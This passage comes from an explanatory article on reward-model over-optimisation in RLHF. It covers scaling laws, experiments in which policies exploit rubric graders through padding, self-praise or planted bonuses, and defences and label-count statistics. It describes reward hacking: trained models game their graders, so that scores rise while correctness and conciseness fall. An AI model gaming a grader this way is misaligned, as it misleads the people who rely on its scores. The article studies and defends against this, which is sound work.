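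Training also magnified patterns that the labels hardly supported. In one dataset for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in a list format. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's outputs were in that format. The reward model had been trained on about 22,000 comparisons, and one fitted to fifty comparisons is far more prone to such errors.

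No realistic number of labels rules out over-optimisation in principle. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is hackable if it ranks policies differently from the true reward, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Some change in policy would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. How soon training finds such a change depends on where the proxy is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what counts is the proxy's accuracy among the best responses, which are rare in a small sample from the base model.

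### How far training can go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against these proxies while tracking the gold score.

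They measured distance from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

```
best-of-n:               d × (α - β × d)
reinforcement learning:  d × (α - β × ln d)
```

Best-of-n does not change the policy. It samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as the distance d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where it is up by 1 point. By d = 4 the gain is gone. Halving β doubles both the maximum gain and the distance at which it occurs.

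Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why true reward falls short of the reward model's score. First, selecting the highest-scoring outputs partly selects for errors that inflate the score. If the errors are random and vary as much as the true reward does, only half of an apparent gain is real. This effect shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it. Second, a relationship such as "longer is better" stops holding for outputs outside the training data, and they attribute the decline in true reward mainly to this.

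More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger models needed nearly as many as smaller ones to improve on that. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. Gao and colleagues note that the 2,000-comparison threshold contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be an artefact of their setup.

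Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Smaller models relied more heavily on response length. Correcting for length in the training formula did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

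Neither study produced a formula for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the reward of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others, so it cannot do better than pick the best of those 2M. The gain over the starting policy therefore obeys

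```
gain <= σ × sqrt( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The table shows the ceiling when K is not the limit.

| Comparisons | Every response relevant (p = 1) | One in a hundred relevant (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0σ | 1.2σ |
| 5,000 | 4.3σ | 3.0σ |

In practice, a learner can achieve less than this. Forty-five error-free comparisons can rank ten responses to one prompt, and the best of ten is on average 1.5σ above the mean. The formula also suggests limiting the divergence to about ln(pM), because going further brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. That limit is less than 5 for fifty comparisons and about 13 for 300,000.

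In experiments with M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000, the best gain grew with the square root of ln M. This curve explained 97–99% of the variation between reward models when the labels were clean, and about 95–96% when a third of them were flipped, mostly on close pairs. For the smallest reward models, plain ln M fitted about equally well. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The curve was smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the older threshold of 2,000 is not universal, perhaps because newer base models need less data to become useful reward models.

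The experiments by Aouad and colleagues used at least 600 comparisons, and they reweighted or selected responses instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one may not suit the other. The experiments also used the gold model's scores to locate each peak. A team with only fifty comparisons does not have those scores, so it cannot locate the peak.

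### When a language model is the grader

Training can also over-optimise against a language model that grades with a rubric, even though that model starts with far more knowledge than a reward model fitted to fifty labels. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each check, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many all three of their reference models, which were frontier models, rejected.

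With the weak grader, the share of credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

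A more accurate grader did not solve the whole problem, because the rubric was only a proxy for quality. After medical training with the strong grader, the reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers with more claims scored well. This is close to the example of length and accuracy. However, all the judges were models and could share biases.

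The same example implies that a model will find a grader's flaw sooner during training if the feature the flaw rewards tends to appear in good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting flaws in a grader, each of which gave a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. From the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers.

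| Planted bonus, instruction-following task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Three more runs on medical questions followed the same pattern. In two other settings the policy never found the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature. Six runs are too few to prove the cause, but the pattern is a problem for anyone with few labels, since a feature that correlates with quality is also the hardest to distinguish from quality in a small dataset. Training with such a bonus can leave the policy worse than it was before training. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean grader, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

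### Defences and the labels they need

| Defence | Human labels beyond the training set | Main other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from the starting policy | None to apply it, some to choose its strength | Less improvement |
| Ensemble of reward models | None to apply it | Training and running several models |
| Randomly dropping rubric criteria | None to apply it | Very little |
| Early stopping | A fresh batch at every check | Delay while people judge |
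| Relabelling current outputs | A new set in every round | Retraining |

**Distance penalty.** The usual penalty reduces the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(fitted reward / penalty strength) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, a strength of 1 raises the ratio of the padded answer's probability to the short accurate one's to 4.5 times its starting value. A strength of 5 raises it to only 1.35 times, but holds back good changes in the same way. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in a wrong direction but doesn't correct the direction. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result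 may depend on the training settings.

**Pessimism over an ensemble.** Several reward models score each output, and the policy's reward is a cautious combination of the scores, such as their average minus their standard deviation. An output that only one model scores highly then gets a low reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the starting policy's summaries. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. Those picked by an ensemble of five won 90% when the five were pretrained separately and 87.3% when they shared their pretraining. Plain averaging usually did about as well as the more cautious combinations, so most of the benefit came from cancelling individual models' errors.

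An ensemble cannot cancel an error that all its members share. The shift toward lists also happened with the ensemble, and summaries doubled in length. If the better answer in every training pair is longer, the models will all tend to reward length and give padded answers similarly high scores. With only fifty labels, accidental patterns like this are likely.

**Dropping criteria.** *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so the policy cannot rely on satisfying any one of them. All the rollouts for a prompt are graded on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Without dropout, Qwen3-8B's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% on HealthBench's hard questions around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score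 fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Dropping half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science ones. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The ordinary science run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it at its peak would have given a higher score than dropping criteria and training on.

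Choosing when to stop training early normally requires judgements of the model's current outputs. Ye and Benton used 100 expert judgements for each check and saw over-optimisation against an unadjusted grader begin within a few hundred steps. The starting point varied between runs on identical data, so a team cannot reuse a stopping time from an earlier run, even its own.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no labels. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and ask how much less likely the same policy finds those responses when the rubric is absent:

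```
gap = average log-probability without the rubric
      - average log-probability with the rubric
```

The gap starts negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' score. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not reveal the over-optimisation. But using the gap to detect over-optimisation assumes that the rubric is correct. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the reference models preferred the untrained model when they judged without the rubric.

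Collecting fresh labels lets the reward model learn from comparisons of the current policy's outputs. In the earlier example, the labels would finally compare padded answers with short ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of relabelling with small models, collecting simulated preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. The gap between the proxy and the gold model narrowed every round, but most versions gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

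The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so it is better to check for it early than late. Fifty labels spread over four rounds would be twelve or thirteen per round, far fewer than any number tested.

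Defences that need no extra labels therefore mostly limit or delay the damage from over-optimisation, while locating or correcting it requires new labels. When the labelling budget is small, a strong penalty and a short training run are the least demanding protection, but they leave only a small improvement that is hard to measure.

### How many labels show that training worked

Suppose that people compare outputs from the trained policy and the starting policy on 50 prompts and prefer the trained one 30 times. The win rate is 60%, with a standard error of

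```
sqrt( 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 ) = 0.069
```

The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the result is compatible with no improvement or even a slight decline. If the true win rate is 60%, a test on 50 comparisons will detect the improvement less than a third of the time. The table shows how many comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
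|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

Fifty validation labels can thus confirm a large improvement but not a modest one. Label noise increases the number of labels needed. If the trained policy's output is truly better on 60% of prompts and a quarter of the judgements are flipped at random, people will prefer it only 55% of the time, and the number needed rises from 190 to 780.

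Choosing among saved copies of the policy also introduces a bias. If ten copies are all exactly as good as the starting policy, and each is compared with it 50 separate times, the highest win rate among the ten will be about 61% on average. The team would have used 500 labels to find an improvement that does not exist, and would need new labels to discover this.

Any claim of label efficiency should therefore count validation labels. Suppose that a new method trains on 50 labels and matches a baseline that trains on 500, and that each needs another 190 labels to show that it worked. The totals are 240 and 690, so the saving is less than threefold, compared with tenfold for training labels alone. The count should also include labels used to choose an example, a rubric, a penalty or a stopping point, and the benchmark answers used in the experiments with one maths problem.

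Reusable reference answers reduce the number of labels needed, but a team has to collect new comparisons whenever the policy changes. A language model judge can supply thousands of comparisons cheaply, but if it resembles the training grader, it may share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models revealed less over-optimisation than a separate language model did.

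### Rare failures and changes outside the task

An average win rate can hide a rare but serious failure. If people inspect 50 outputs and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs inspected, so showing that failures occur in fewer than one output in a thousand requires about 3,000 inspections with no failures found. If reviewers miss a quarter of failures, it requires about 4,000.

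Showing that training has made a rare failure more common is harder still. People would have to inspect about 2,300 outputs from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. An automatic screen can save labels by sending people only suspicious outputs, but only for the kinds of failure it can detect.

Training on a few examples can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In Köksal and Alatan's satellite-imagery experiments, training a model to locate objects in a single image improved its scene classification, and the model trained on 2,000 images had less general knowledge of satellite imagery than the one trained on 128. Testing only object location would have missed both effects. A team needs separate validation labels for each additional kind of behaviour it wants to check.
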